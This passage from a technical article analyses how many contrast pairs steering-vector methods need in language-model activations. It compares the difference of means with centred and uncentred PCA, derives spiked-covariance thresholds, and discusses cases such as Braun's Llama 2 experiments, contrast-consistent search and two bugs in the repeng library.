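where Σ_z is the covariance of the random examples. The proof takes a few lines, because the mean of the fixed examples is a constant and contributes no variance. For logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, they proved that the variance also falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large, under mild conditions. This took more work, since the two classes become infinitely unbalanced.

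Their experiments covered images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models, including the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. For each N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors from fresh random samples, measured how much the vectors varied, and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout. The difference of means followed this pattern most closely and was the most stable method for a given computing time in their comparison on tabular data.

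The fits for the classifiers were looser. In one layer of a text classifier, the curve for logistic regression was 4.02/N + 0.121. At N = 300, the constant is about nine times as large as the 4.02/N term. The matching curve for the difference of means was 2.42/N plus a constant of practically zero.

N counts only the random examples, so this variance measures how much the vector changes across redraws of those examples with the positives fixed. It can fall to zero while the vector is still far from the population direction. With 50 fixed positives in the weak case and unlimited negatives, repeated runs would give almost identical vectors, but their alignment with the population direction would be only 0.55. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples, and the vectors also became more stable as that number grew.

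Even when the vector was stable, one common measure computed from it still varied between runs. This measure is the share of a class's inputs for which moving along the vector raises the model's score for that class. Its variance often stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs so close to the borderline that tiny changes in the vector affect whether they are counted, and they recommend averaging the measure over several runs.

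### Convergence in Llama 2-7B-Chat

We can check this against Braun's experiment with contrast pairs from a real language model. For each of the 36 behaviours, he recorded layer 13 activations for 500 pairs with filled-in answers and used their mean difference as a reference vector. He drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, computed a vector from each, and took its cosine with the reference. He repeated this 25 times for each subset size. For most behaviours, the average cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases.

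These cosines overstate the true alignment, since the subsets are part of the reference and share its noise. The reference also has noise of its own, which works in the opposite direction. Both effects can be calculated. Let m be the size of the subset. The m shared pairs carry a weight of 1/m in the subset mean and 1/500 in the reference, so the expected dot product of the two noise averages is

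m · (1/m) · (1/500) · tr(Σ) = tr(Σ)/500

The dot product of the two vectors is therefore about ‖μ‖²(1 + t/500), which is also the squared length of the reference. The squared length of the subset vector is about ‖μ‖²(1 + t/m). Dividing by the two lengths gives

cosine ≈ √[(1 + t/500) / (1 + t/m)]

Even pure noise would give a cosine of √(m/500), or 0.45 at 100 pairs.

A cosine of 0.9 at m = 100 gives t = 31, and a cosine of 0.95 at m = 150 gives t = 24. These values of t imply single-pair cosines of 0.18 and 0.20, close to the strong case.

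| Subset size | Cosine with the reference | Implied t | Implied c | True alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 31 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The correction is small because the reference is quite accurate, with an alignment of about 0.97. Most behaviours exceeded both marks, so the marks are lower bounds for those behaviours rather than averages.

Vector lengths can also be used to estimate c, because the average length of a pair difference divided by the length of the 500-pair mean is approximately 1/c when t is much smaller than 500. Braun found ratios near 2 (c of about 0.5) for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 (c below 0.25) for the hardest. By the sample-size rule, an alignment of 0.9 would take 13 pairs for the easiest behaviours and more than 60 for the hardest. In the convergence curves, the vectors for easily steered behaviours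 also generally stabilized first.

The behaviours with higher directional agreement steered more strongly and had fewer questions on which steering backfired. Braun favours the explanation that a single direction describes the hard behaviours poorly, a problem that more pairs would not fix. This is more likely to be the main reason than sampling error, because Braun built the vectors for that comparison from 250 pairs, which gives an alignment of about 0.96 even at c = 0.2.

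The earlier cosines above 0.99 between vectors from repeated samples of 200 or more pairs seem too high by this formula. Two independent samples of 200 would reach that cosine only if c were at least 0.58, and at c = 0.2 their cosine would be about 0.89. Overlap between the samples could explain part of the gap, since each dataset has only 1,000 questions. Some prompt types are also far more consistent than others. With instructions in the prompt and no filled-in answer, vectors from ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours. This implies a c of about 0.7, though the shared wording of the instructions may inflate it.

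The formula gives an average cosine, but for some of the hardest behaviours the cosines vary widely. With filled-in answers and no instructions, the subset vectors for one of these behaviours had an average cosine of 0.19 with the reference and a standard deviation of 0.65, so some must have pointed almost the opposite way. Noise spread evenly across directions would keep the cosines within a few hundredths of their average. A few directions must therefore hold much of the noise, and the reference vector must point partly along them. The answer letter is a likely source of this noise. For a behaviour like this, an estimate based on c alone gives too few pairs, and balancing the letters exactly may help more than adding pairs.

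## How many pairs PCA needs

To calculate a mean difference, researchers must know which member of each pair carries the concept. Sometimes they don't. Suppose that each pair consists of one yes-or-no question, answered "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and that the concept is truth. Exactly one of the two answers is true, but without an answer key nobody can say which. Apart from the shift between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation is then

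δᵢ = rᵢμ + εᵢ

Here μ is the concept shift from false to true, and the sign rᵢ is +1 if the true answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No".

If both signs are equally common, the population mean of these differences is zero. In a sample of n differences, the signs rarely cancel exactly, so the average still has a component along μ, about 1/√n as long as μ. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so an average of 1,000 unsorted pair differences is typically no better aligned with the concept than a single difference.

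Uncentred PCA avoids this problem because it depends only on the products δᵢδᵢᵀ, which stay the same when δᵢ changes sign. Putting the two examples in each pair in the right order therefore doesn't help uncentred PCA, so the sample sizes below apply to it with or without labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction. The method builds pairs of "Yes" and "No" answers and records the activation at the last token of each. It then subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", to remove the shift between the two words.

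This subtraction works best when the true answers are evenly divided. If 90% of them were "Yes", subtracting the two means would also remove most of the truth shift, leaving a signal strength of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 36%, of s. Burns and colleagues balanced their labels.

The method then trains a probe that converts an activation into a probability of being true. Two requirements take the place of labels. The probabilities for the two answers to a question, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training minimises the average of

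[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

With the first term alone, a probe could output 0.5 for everything. With the second alone, it could output 0 for everything.

Burns and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on the same normalised pair differences. For the first, they ran PCA and split the questions by whether each fell above or below zero on the first component. The second searched for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising the variance within the clusters relative to the total variance. It resembles linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique for separating labelled classes, but needs no labels. They tested the methods on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions.

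| Method | Uses labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, with answers balanced 50/50 | No | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% |
| PCA on pair differences | No | 70.1% |
| Two-cluster search on pair differences | No | 70.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

PCA reached about 98% of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search, and the cluster search about 99%. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap is small. Contrast-consistent search also learns where to place the boundary between true and false, while PCA always places it at zero, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs and their normalisation rather than from the training objective of contrast-consistent search.

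The averages cover five models. On one of them, RoBERTa, PCA scored higher than contrast-consistent search, 65.7% to 62.1%. The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. On T0, PCA scored 65.3%, compared with 77.6% for contrast-consistent search.

A little algebra suggests why the methods usually agree. Let x and y be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair onto a direction u. PCA looks for the u that maximises the average of

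(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

The first two terms are large when both projections are far from zero, which is similar to requiring the probabilities to be confident. The last term adds to the total when x and y have opposite signs, which is similar to requiring the probabilities to add up to 1.

Like PCA, the other unsupervised methods do not determine the sign of the direction, so Burns and colleagues scored each direction with both signs and kept the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" should produce a statement on the false side.

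PCA was trained on samples of 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, with 32 samples of each size. More pairs improved accuracy, but it was often good with very few. A single pair was sometimes enough, though results varied widely between datasets.

The even-noise model predicts something similar for strong concepts. A direction with alignment A assigns the correct sign to a new pair with probability Φ(A√s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A direction taken from one pair difference has an alignment of about c, so this probability is Φ(0.2 × 13.1), or more than 99%, in the strong case and about 61% in the weak case. A direction from one pair can therefore classify new pairs accurately even when its alignment is only 0.2.

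### Ten gender pairs

Researchers used PCA on contrasting pairs before language models of this kind existed. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied gender in a word embedding, which assigns each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Their embedding was built from Google News articles and had 300 dimensions. They ran PCA on the differences within ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and the first component explained most of the variance.

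These results illustrate the idea more than they test it. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and the pairs were obvious examples of the concept. The paper's plot of words sorted along the she–he direction also shows only a subset of the words, to keep it legible, with no explanation of how that subset was selected.

However, sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the large first component. With ten vectors of noise spread evenly across 300 dimensions, the first component would typically hold about 14% of the variance, only slightly more than an equal share of 10%. The ten differences must have had something in common, but PCA cannot establish whether it was only gender.

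### How noise can hide a spike

When the signs are random, the concept disappears from the mean but not from the covariance. Averaging δδᵀ over the population gives

μμᵀ + σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is (1 + s)σ² along the concept and σ² in every direction at right angles to it. This is a spiked covariance model with one spike, a model that Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, credit to the statistician Iain Johnstone. With unlimited data, the top eigenvector would point exactly along μ.

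A small sample looks very different, even when it contains nothing but noise. Take 50 noise vectors in 4,096 dimensions. They span only 50 directions, so the sample matrix has 50 nonzero eigenvalues, and these must account for a total variance of about 4,096σ². Their average is therefore about 82σ², although the true variance is σ² in every direction. The eigenvalues also spread out around their average, and the largest is close to

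(1 + √γ)²σ²

or 101σ² in this example. In the weak case the true variance along the concept is 19σ². This is far more than in any other direction, but PCA ranks directions by their variance in the sample, where pure noise can reach 101σ².

Nadler (2008), in *Finite Sample Approximation Results for Principal Component Analysis*, gives a quick argument for where the noise takes over. The concept's eigenvalue should be roughly its true variance, (1 + s)σ², plus the γσ² that a small sample adds. Setting this equal to the largest noise eigenvalue gives

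1 + s + γ = 1 + 2√γ + γ

and so s = 2√γ. Since γ = d/n, PCA would need n = 4d/s² pairs to detect the concept.

The dependence on d and s is right, but the number of pairs is four times too high. The argument leaves out a further source of variance. Some of the noise happens to line up with the signs in any given sample, and the top eigenvector tilts towards it, which increases the variance it captures. When n and d are both large, the concept's eigenvalue is actually

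(1 + s)(1 + γ/s)σ² = (1 + s + γ + γ/s)σ²

With the extra term γ/s, the comparison becomes s + γ/s = 2√γ. Multiplying by s and rearranging gives (s − √γ)² = 0, so the true threshold is s = √γ, or n = d/s² pairs. With fewer pairs, the formula does not describe any eigenvalue of the sample matrix, and the largest eigenvalue stays at the noise level.

This threshold is known as the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005). In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, they proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that the critical value was the same for real data. They wrote that this value came from the details of the computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. Baik and Silverstein extended the eigenvalue result to non-Gaussian data and remarked that it would be interesting to have a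 simple heuristic derivation, which Nadler set out to provide.

Bandeira and colleagues illustrate the transition with simulated samples of 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, where √γ is about 0.71. For a spike with s = 1.5, the formula gives an eigenvalue of 3.3, above the noise eigenvalues, which end at about 2.9. For s = 0.5, the spike has 50% more variance than any other direction in the population, but its eigenvalue does not stand out.

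More data lowers the threshold because γ falls as n rises. In the limit where n is far larger than d, every spike exceeds the threshold (*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, 2026).

### The price of not knowing the signs

For large n and d, the squared alignment of the first component is zero when s is at or below √γ. Above that point it is

A² = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

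Paul and Nadler each derived this result. Nadler's proof allows any random multiplier of μ with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment, so the data along the concept direction don't have to be Gaussian. Random signs meet these conditions, and the concept can also be stronger in some pairs than in others.

The mean difference of correctly sorted pairs has a squared alignment of s/(s + γ), which is the same as 1/(1 + γ/s). Therefore

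A² for PCA = (A² for the mean difference) × (1 − γ/s²)

and the factor 1 − γ/s² is the price of not knowing the signs.

The first component is a weighted sum of the pair differences, w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If the weights were the true signs, the sum would point in the same direction as the mean difference of the sorted pairs. PCA has to estimate the signs from the dot products between pair differences. Each dot product is rᵢrⱼ‖μ‖² plus noise of about √d·σ². In the weak case, the signal is 18σ² in size and the noise is about 64σ², so one dot product barely indicates whether two pairs have the same sign. Fifty pairs provide 1,225 dot products, which are enough to get about 94% of the signs right.

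The formula becomes simpler in terms of numbers of pairs. Let n* = d/s² be the threshold, and let t = d/s as before. Then

A² ≈ (n − n*) / (n + t)

In the weak case, n* is 4,096/324, or 12.6, so PCA needs at least 13 pairs to find anything in theory.

| Pairs, n | Alignment of the mean difference, signs known | Alignment of PCA, signs unknown | Largest noise eigenvalue | Concept's eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
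| 10 | 0.205 | 0 | 451σ² | None |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.37 | 101σ² | 105σ² |
| 200 | 0.684 | 0.66 | 31σ² | 41σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.903 | 0.90 | 9σ² | 23σ² |

The loss is total at ten pairs and negligible at 1,000, so labelling weak pairs would help a researcher a lot with ten of them but hardly at all with 1,000.

In the strong case, n* is 0.14, less than a single pair. With ten pairs, PCA's alignment is 0.539, compared with 0.542 for the mean difference.

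Solving for n gives the number of pairs needed for a target alignment when the signs are unknown:

n = t·A²/(1 − A²) + n*/(1 − A²)

The first term is the sample-size rule for the mean difference, and the second is the number of extra pairs PCA needs. For an alignment of 0.9 in the weak case, the mean difference needs 970 pairs and PCA needs 67 more, an increase of 7%.

The threshold depends on the single-pair cosine as

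n* = (1 − c²)² / (d·c⁴)

When c is small, halving it multiplies n* by about 16 but t by only about four, so the gap between n* and t widens steeply as the signal weakens. The following figures are for 4,096 dimensions.

| Single-pair cosine, c | Threshold, n* | Pairs for A = 0.9, signs known | Pairs for A = 0.9, signs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,525 | 10,700 | 18,700 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 1,700 | 1,910 |
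| 0.1 | 2.4 | 422 | 435 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 102 | 103 |

For a given c, the threshold falls as the dimension d grows, whereas the rule for the mean difference does not depend on d. The average cosine between two pair differences with the same sign stays at c², but the random variation around it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so each comparison becomes more informative.

In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is below one pair whenever the single-pair cosine c is above about 0.12. The cosines implied by Braun's experiments with Llama 2-7B-Chat were around 0.2 or higher for most behaviours. If the noise were even, PCA would do almost as well as the mean difference on nearly all of them, and the threshold would matter only for much weaker signals.

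Below the threshold, a cleverer method would not generally help. Feldman and colleagues report that no method can recover even part of the true direction when the data are Gaussian and the direction is equally likely to point anywhere. The exception is a sparse direction, which has only a few nonzero coordinates. Setting the small entries of the sample covariance matrix to zero before running PCA can recover such a direction below the usual threshold if it has at most on the order of √n nonzero coordinates. With 50 pairs, √n is about 7, so a concept spread across hundreds of the 4,096 coordinates would not be nearly sparse enough.

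### What happens in finite samples

The threshold is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite n and d. With ten pairs in the weak case, the limiting formula gives an alignment of zero, but a real sample would do slightly better. A random mixture of the ten pair differences would typically have an alignment of about 0.07, the same as a single pair, and averaging the differences with every sign known would give 0.205. PCA should fall between the two.

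The alignment can also drop abruptly in a single dataset. In one of Nadler's simulations, with 50 samples in 200 dimensions, he kept the signal fixed and gradually increased the noise level σ. The alignment declined smoothly until σ reached about 1.85, then dropped sharply because a noise eigenvalue had exceeded the signal's and the first component had switched to a random direction. The limiting formula puts this threshold slightly higher, at σ = 1.98.

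In a second simulation, Nadler instead increased the number of samples, using 600 dimensions and s = 4, which puts the threshold at 37.5 samples. At 77 samples, about twice the threshold, a noise eigenvalue briefly matched the concept's and the alignment collapsed. It returned to around 0.5 as the sample grew. A researcher who stopped at 77 would have had a nearly useless direction, even though slightly smaller and larger samples gave reasonable ones.

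In the weak case with 50 pairs, PCA also risks picking a noise direction, because the concept's eigenvalue is only about 4% above the largest noise eigenvalue. A mean difference with known signs can't fail this way because it doesn't depend on which eigenvalue is largest.

Nadler also derived results for fixed n and d. Further above the threshold, when the noise is small, the sine of the angle between the first component and the true direction averages about √(γ/s), which equals √(t/n). For the strong case with 200 pairs, this gives 0.35, close to the 0.33 from the limiting formula.

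### A fixed number of pairs in growing dimension

Letting n and d grow together is a mathematical convenience, and 50 pairs in 4,096 dimensions might seem closer to a limit in which n stays fixed while d grows. Hall, Marron and Neeman showed that in this limit the noise vectors are nearly equal in length and all lie about √(2d)·σ from one another. They therefore sit near the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, which has no direction of greatest variance for PCA to find.

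Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA Consistency in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Context*, showed how large a spike must be to break this symmetry for any fixed number of samples. The angle between the first component and the true direction tends to zero if the variance along the spike grows faster than d, and to 90 degrees if it grows more slowly.

A spike that grows in proportion to d falls between these outcomes. Jung, Sen and Marron worked out this case, and Shen, Shen and Marron (2012) describe the result in *A General Framework for Consistency of Principal Component Analysis*. For Gaussian data, the squared alignment tends to

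χ²ₙ / (χ²ₙ + d/λ)

where λ is the variance along the spike in units of σ², and χ²ₙ is the sum of n squared standard normal variables. This sum averages n but varies from sample to sample, because in Gaussian data the concept is stronger in some pairs than in others. The variation matters most when n is tiny. With five pairs and d/λ = 24, a sum one standard deviation below its average would give an alignment of 0.27, and one standard deviation above would give 0.50.

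If every pair instead shows the concept at the same strength, with only the sign unknown, the sum of squares is exactly n. Since d/λ is approximately t, the squared alignment becomes n/(n + t), the same formula as for the mean difference. In this limit, PCA recovers all the signs, so not knowing them in advance doesn't reduce the alignment.

The spike's growth rate with d only makes sense as a comparison between models, since each model has a single d. Because c² = s/(s + d), the single-pair cosine c stays the same in wider models if the spike s grows in proportion to d. If s stayed the same instead, c would shrink as d grew, and a fixed number of pairs would eventually fail to recover the direction.

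For 50 pairs in the strong case, both limits give an alignment of 0.82. In the weak case, the limit with n fixed and the spike proportional to d gives 0.42, while the limit with n and d growing together gives 0.37. The difference comes from wrongly inferred signs, which the fixed-n limit leaves out. The formula with n and d growing together is therefore better for 50 pairs, even though d is 82 times n. It also covers strong signals, since γ/s² is then close to zero. With only a handful of pairs, the fixed-n results better show how much the alignment depends on chance. Jung and Marron compare choosing between the limits to choosing between the normal and Poisson approximations to the binomial distribution, where the data determine which is more informative.

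Shen and colleagues connect the two limits by letting n, d and the spike grow at different rates. In their framework, the first component converges to the true direction when d/(nλ) tends to zero, which requires n to become many times larger than t. The threshold n* only marks where PCA starts to find the concept. In the weak case, n* is 13 pairs and t is 228.

Uneven noise moves the threshold. Nadler derived a version for noise whose variance, ρ, differs between directions. If α is the total variance along the concept, PCA detects the concept when

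average of [ρ/(α − ρ)]² < 1/γ

where the average runs over all the noise directions. With even noise, ρ is always σ² and α − ρ is sσ², which brings back the condition s > √γ. Now suppose that a tenth of the directions have eleven times as much noise variance as the others, while the average variance remains σ². In the weak case, the threshold rises from 13 pairs to about 70. This calculation still assumes that no noise direction has as much variance as the concept. If one does, PCA can return that direction instead, however many pairs there are.

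## Why PCA can return the wrong direction

When noise is equal in all directions, collecting more pairs brings the first component of uncentred PCA closer to the concept shift. Centring, which subtracts the average pair difference before PCA runs, can make PCA return a different direction however many pairs there are. So can a nuisance direction, along which pair differences vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, if it holds more variance than the concept does.

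### What centring removes

Standard PCA software subtracts the average of its inputs. When every input is a positive activation minus a negative one, that average is the mean difference, so the software discards a good estimate of the concept shift before it starts. What remains depends on whether the concept is stronger in some pairs than in others. Suppose that

δᵢ = aᵢμ + εᵢ

where the strength aᵢ averages 1 and has standard deviation κ, independently of the noise. The average of a² is 1 + κ², so averaging δδᵀ over the population gives

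(1 + κ²)μμᵀ + σ²I

Centring subtracts μμᵀ from this and leaves

κ²μμᵀ + σ²I

The signal strength available to PCA falls from (1 + κ²)s to κ²s. If every pair shows the concept equally strongly, κ is 0, the variance is the same in every direction, and the first component reflects only sampling noise. The sample-size formula for PCA gives these figures for the strong case:

| Variation in the concept's strength, κ | Signal strength after centring | Pairs for A = 0.9, centred PCA | Pairs for A = 0.9, uncentred PCA |
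|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough | 103 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 17,600 | 102 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 1,230 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 420 | 82 |
| 1 | 171 | 103 | 51 |

The mean difference needs about 102 pairs in every row. Uncentred PCA needs fewer when the concept's strength varies a lot between pairs, because it gives more weight to the pairs that show the concept strongly. Centred PCA does worst with well-made pairs, in which the concept changes by the same amount in every pair.

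The table assumes that the noise has equal variance in every direction. If it doesn't, PCA after centring ranks any nuisance direction whose extra variance exceeds κ²‖μ‖² above the concept. In the strong case with κ = 0.3, a direction with 0.4% of the noise variance is enough to outrank the concept.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses the centred variant in one of its recipes. The recipe stacks and centres the activation differences from individual prompts, combines the leading principal directions, weighted by the variance they explain, and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference. If all the differences run from negative to positive, the leading directions describe how individual prompts depart from the mean difference. Checking the vector's length would not reveal this, because rescaling makes the length plausible in any case.

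Centring helps when the average contains something unwanted, such as the shift between "Yes" and "No" in the pairs Burns and colleagues used.

### Random signs

*Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced linear artificial tomography, a PCA-based method for reading concepts from activations. For a process such as lying or following instructions, the method flips the sign of every other pair difference before running PCA. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) chooses the signs at random instead.

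Flipping the signs of some differences helps only because it shrinks the average that the software subtracts before PCA. Signs don't affect uncentred PCA, so turning off centring has the same benefit without any flips. If a fraction f of the differences keep their original sign, the average contains (2f − 1)μ, and centring leaves 4f(1 − f) of the concept's signal strength when the concept is equally strong in every pair. An even split preserves all of it, and a 60–40 split preserves 96%.

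When independent coin tosses set the signs of n pairs, centring removes an average of 1/n of the signal strength. This is negligible for 100 pairs but can matter for very small samples. *Representation Engineering* describes sets of 5 to 128 stimuli as typically effective. With five pairs, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the signs match, in which case centring removes the whole average. Alternating the signs prevents this, because five pairs always split 3–2 and centring removes only 4% of the signal strength.

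*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses PCA with balanced signs to find a direction from slow, verbose reasoning to fast, concise reasoning. It takes 4,000 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, reverses half of the differences, and runs PCA on the combined set. It then orients the resulting component by checking whether the unreversed differences score positive on average. In the last few layers of each model, the component distinguished the two orientations on about 2,000 new pairs with close to 100% accuracy. PCA therefore found a direction related to the contrast, but when a contrast is strong, a direction only modestly aligned with the concept direction can also reach that accuracy.

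For concepts such as truthfulness, *Representation Engineering* instead takes differences between the activations of two stimuli, usually without labels. If a researcher pairs texts at random from two equally common classes, half of the pairs come from a single class, so their differences contain no concept shift. The other differences contain +μ or −μ equally often. The average difference is zero, so centring does no harm, but the signal strength falls to s/2. In the strong case, PCA would need about 208 pairs instead of 103 to reach an alignment of 0.9.

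### A fixed positive prompt in repeng

repeng is an open-source library for building steering vectors. In July 2026, the blogger bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, described a case in which its PCA option ignores the concept entirely. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", while the negative prompt varied over a list of baseline words.

Let p be the activation for the fixed positive prompt, vᵢ the activation for negative prompt i, and v̄ the average of the negatives. The mean difference is p − v̄. Centring turns each pair difference into

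(p − vᵢ) − (p − v̄) = −(vᵢ − v̄)

so the positive activation drops out, and PCA returns the top component of the negatives. bamdad measured the cosine between the two directions and found 1.000 at every layer, as the algebra requires. The vector would have been the same if the positive prompt had been about volcanoes.

PCA vectors computed from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. The 0.98 is partly a result of the design, because both halves contain the same positive activation, which comes from a single sentence. Any quirk of that sentence is part of the mean difference in both halves, and adding more baseline words will not remove it.

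bamdad limits the claim to fixed positive prompts and does not say that repeng fails in its normal use, where the positives vary. In that case, the cancellation is no longer exact. However, centring pair differences that all run the same way still removes their mean, so the result depends on how much the strength of the concept varies and on what else varies.

The post also describes a bug in the numerical solver. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, repeng's default setting selects a randomised approximation to PCA, and the library did not fix the random seed, so identical data gave a different vector on each run. The differences were too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.52, at least one of them must have an alignment of 0.87 or less with the concept. An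 exact solver makes the result repeatable, but the result will still be wrong if centring has removed the concept direction.

### A nuisance direction with more variance than the concept

Turning off centring leaves PCA open to nuisance variance. Let g be a direction at right angles to μ, along which pair differences have an extra variance of ω² on top of the even noise. The uncentred matrix is then

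μμᵀ + ω²ggᵀ + σ²I

The eigenvalue is ‖μ‖² + σ² along the concept direction and ω² + σ² along the nuisance direction g. PCA returns the direction with the largest eigenvalue, so with enough pairs it returns g whenever ω² is greater than ‖μ‖².

In the strong case, ‖μ‖² is 171σ². Suppose one nuisance direction has an extra variance of 200σ², which is about 5% of all the noise. Because this is larger than ‖μ‖², the first component of PCA has an alignment of zero with unlimited pairs. The alignment of the mean difference at 200 pairs only falls from 0.945 to 0.942, because the total noise variance rises only from 4,096σ² to 4,296σ².

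More data makes the PCA result worse here. In a finite sample, the nuisance does not average exactly to zero, and this chance imbalance tilts the first component slightly towards the concept, but the tilt shrinks as the sample grows. A typical sample of 1,000 pairs would give an alignment with the concept direction of roughly 0.15, and one of 10,000 pairs roughly 0.05. The vector would also become more repeatable, so comparing vectors from different samples would not reveal the problem.

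If the single-pair cosine is c, the concept direction accounts for a fraction c² of the average squared length of a pair difference. PCA returns a nuisance direction instead when that direction accounts for a larger fraction. This threshold is 25% at c = 0.5, 4% in the strong case and 0.4% in the weak case.

Swapping answer letters can easily create such a direction. If the letters are exactly balanced, their shifts of +b and −b cancel in the mean difference but still add ‖b‖² to the variance along b. Uncentred PCA therefore returns the letter direction if b is orthogonal to the concept shift and longer than it. A nuisance variance of 200σ² corresponds to a letter shift only 8% longer than the concept shift.

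Burns and colleagues point out a more basic problem with variance as a criterion. If a network doubled its activations along one direction and halved the later-layer weights that multiply them, its behaviour would stay the same, but the variance along that direction would quadruple. In the strong case, a nuisance variance of 60σ² would become 240σ², and the first component of PCA would switch from the concept to the nuisance. The mean difference would not change, because the nuisance averages to zero at any scale.

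### Variants of PCA

Researchers also run PCA on activations rather than on pair differences. EasySteer, a steering framework by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), includes a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, leaving +δᵢ/2 for the positive activation and −δᵢ/2 for the negative one. These average to zero, and their covariance is a quarter of the uncentred matrix of pair differences, so this version is equivalent to uncentred PCA of pair differences with perfectly balanced signs. It avoids the centring failure but is still vulnerable to nuisance capture.

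Pooling both classes and subtracting one overall average also preserves the concept. With equal classes, the class means end up at +μ/2 and −μ/2, which contributes ‖μ‖²/4 to the variance along the concept. The disadvantage is that pooling ignores the pairing. Suppose the variance within a class along some nuisance direction is ω₁², and the two members of a pair have correlation ρ along it. The nuisance captures pooled PCA when

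ω₁² > ‖μ‖²/4

and captures PCA of pair differences when

2(1 − ρ)ω₁² > ‖μ‖²

The second condition allows 2/(1 − ρ) times as much nuisance variance. For unrelated texts, ρ is 0 and the factor is 2. For a topic that both members share, with ρ = 0.9, the factor is 20. For a swapped answer letter, ρ is −1 because one member always has (A) when the other has (B), so the factor is 1. Taking differences therefore helps PCA when the members share a topic, but not when their answer letters are swapped.

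| Input to PCA | Variance the concept contributes | Does centring remove the concept? | When a nuisance direction captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair differences, uncentred | ‖μ‖² | No | Variance in the differences above ‖μ‖² |
| Pair differences, centred | κ²‖μ‖² | Yes, unless its strength varies | Variance in the differences above κ²‖μ‖² |
| Pair differences with random signs, centred | About ‖μ‖² | Only by bad luck in tiny samples | Variance in the differences above about ‖μ‖² |
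| Activations minus the pair midpoint | ‖μ‖²/4 | No | Variance in the differences above ‖μ‖² |
| Pooled activations, equal classes | ‖μ‖²/4 | No | Variance within a class above ‖μ‖²/4 |

For simplicity, every row except the second assumes that the concept is equally strong in every pair. If one class is much larger than the other, the concept contributes less to the variance in pooled PCA. With 90% of the texts in one class, it contributes 0.09‖μ‖², compared with 0.25‖μ‖² when the classes are equal in size.

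PCA is still a reasonable choice when the intended change is also the largest one. *SwordBench* (2026) compares steering methods on image representations. Linear artificial tomography steered best on images with added watermarks, and PCA steered best on images with added noise or blur. An artificial watermark or blur is probably a large and consistent change. On the benchmark's more complex real-world images, methods that optimise a direction were better at separating the target feature from others.

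### Why the mean difference suits steering

The optimality of the mean difference under average squared distance, which Im and Li proved, follows from an identity. For any vector v,

average of ‖δ − v‖² = average of ‖δ − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v equals μ.

PCA also minimises a squared distance, with one difference. Suppose we approximate the pair differences using a single direction u. If every pair has to use the same multiple of u, the smallest possible average error is

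average of ‖δ‖² − (u·μ)²

and the best direction is that of μ. If each pair can use its own multiple, the smallest error is

average of ‖δ‖² − average of (u·δ)²

and the best direction is the first component of uncentred PCA. A swapped letter fits well in the second problem, since half the pairs can use a positive multiple and the other half a negative one. A steering vector has to work with the same sign and strength on every input, which matches the first problem.

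The theorem depends on squaring the distance. With unsquared distance, the best vector would be the geometric median of the pair differences, which gives less weight to outliers. The theorem also applies to the whole population and does not cover the error from a small sample.

### The comparison on seven behaviours

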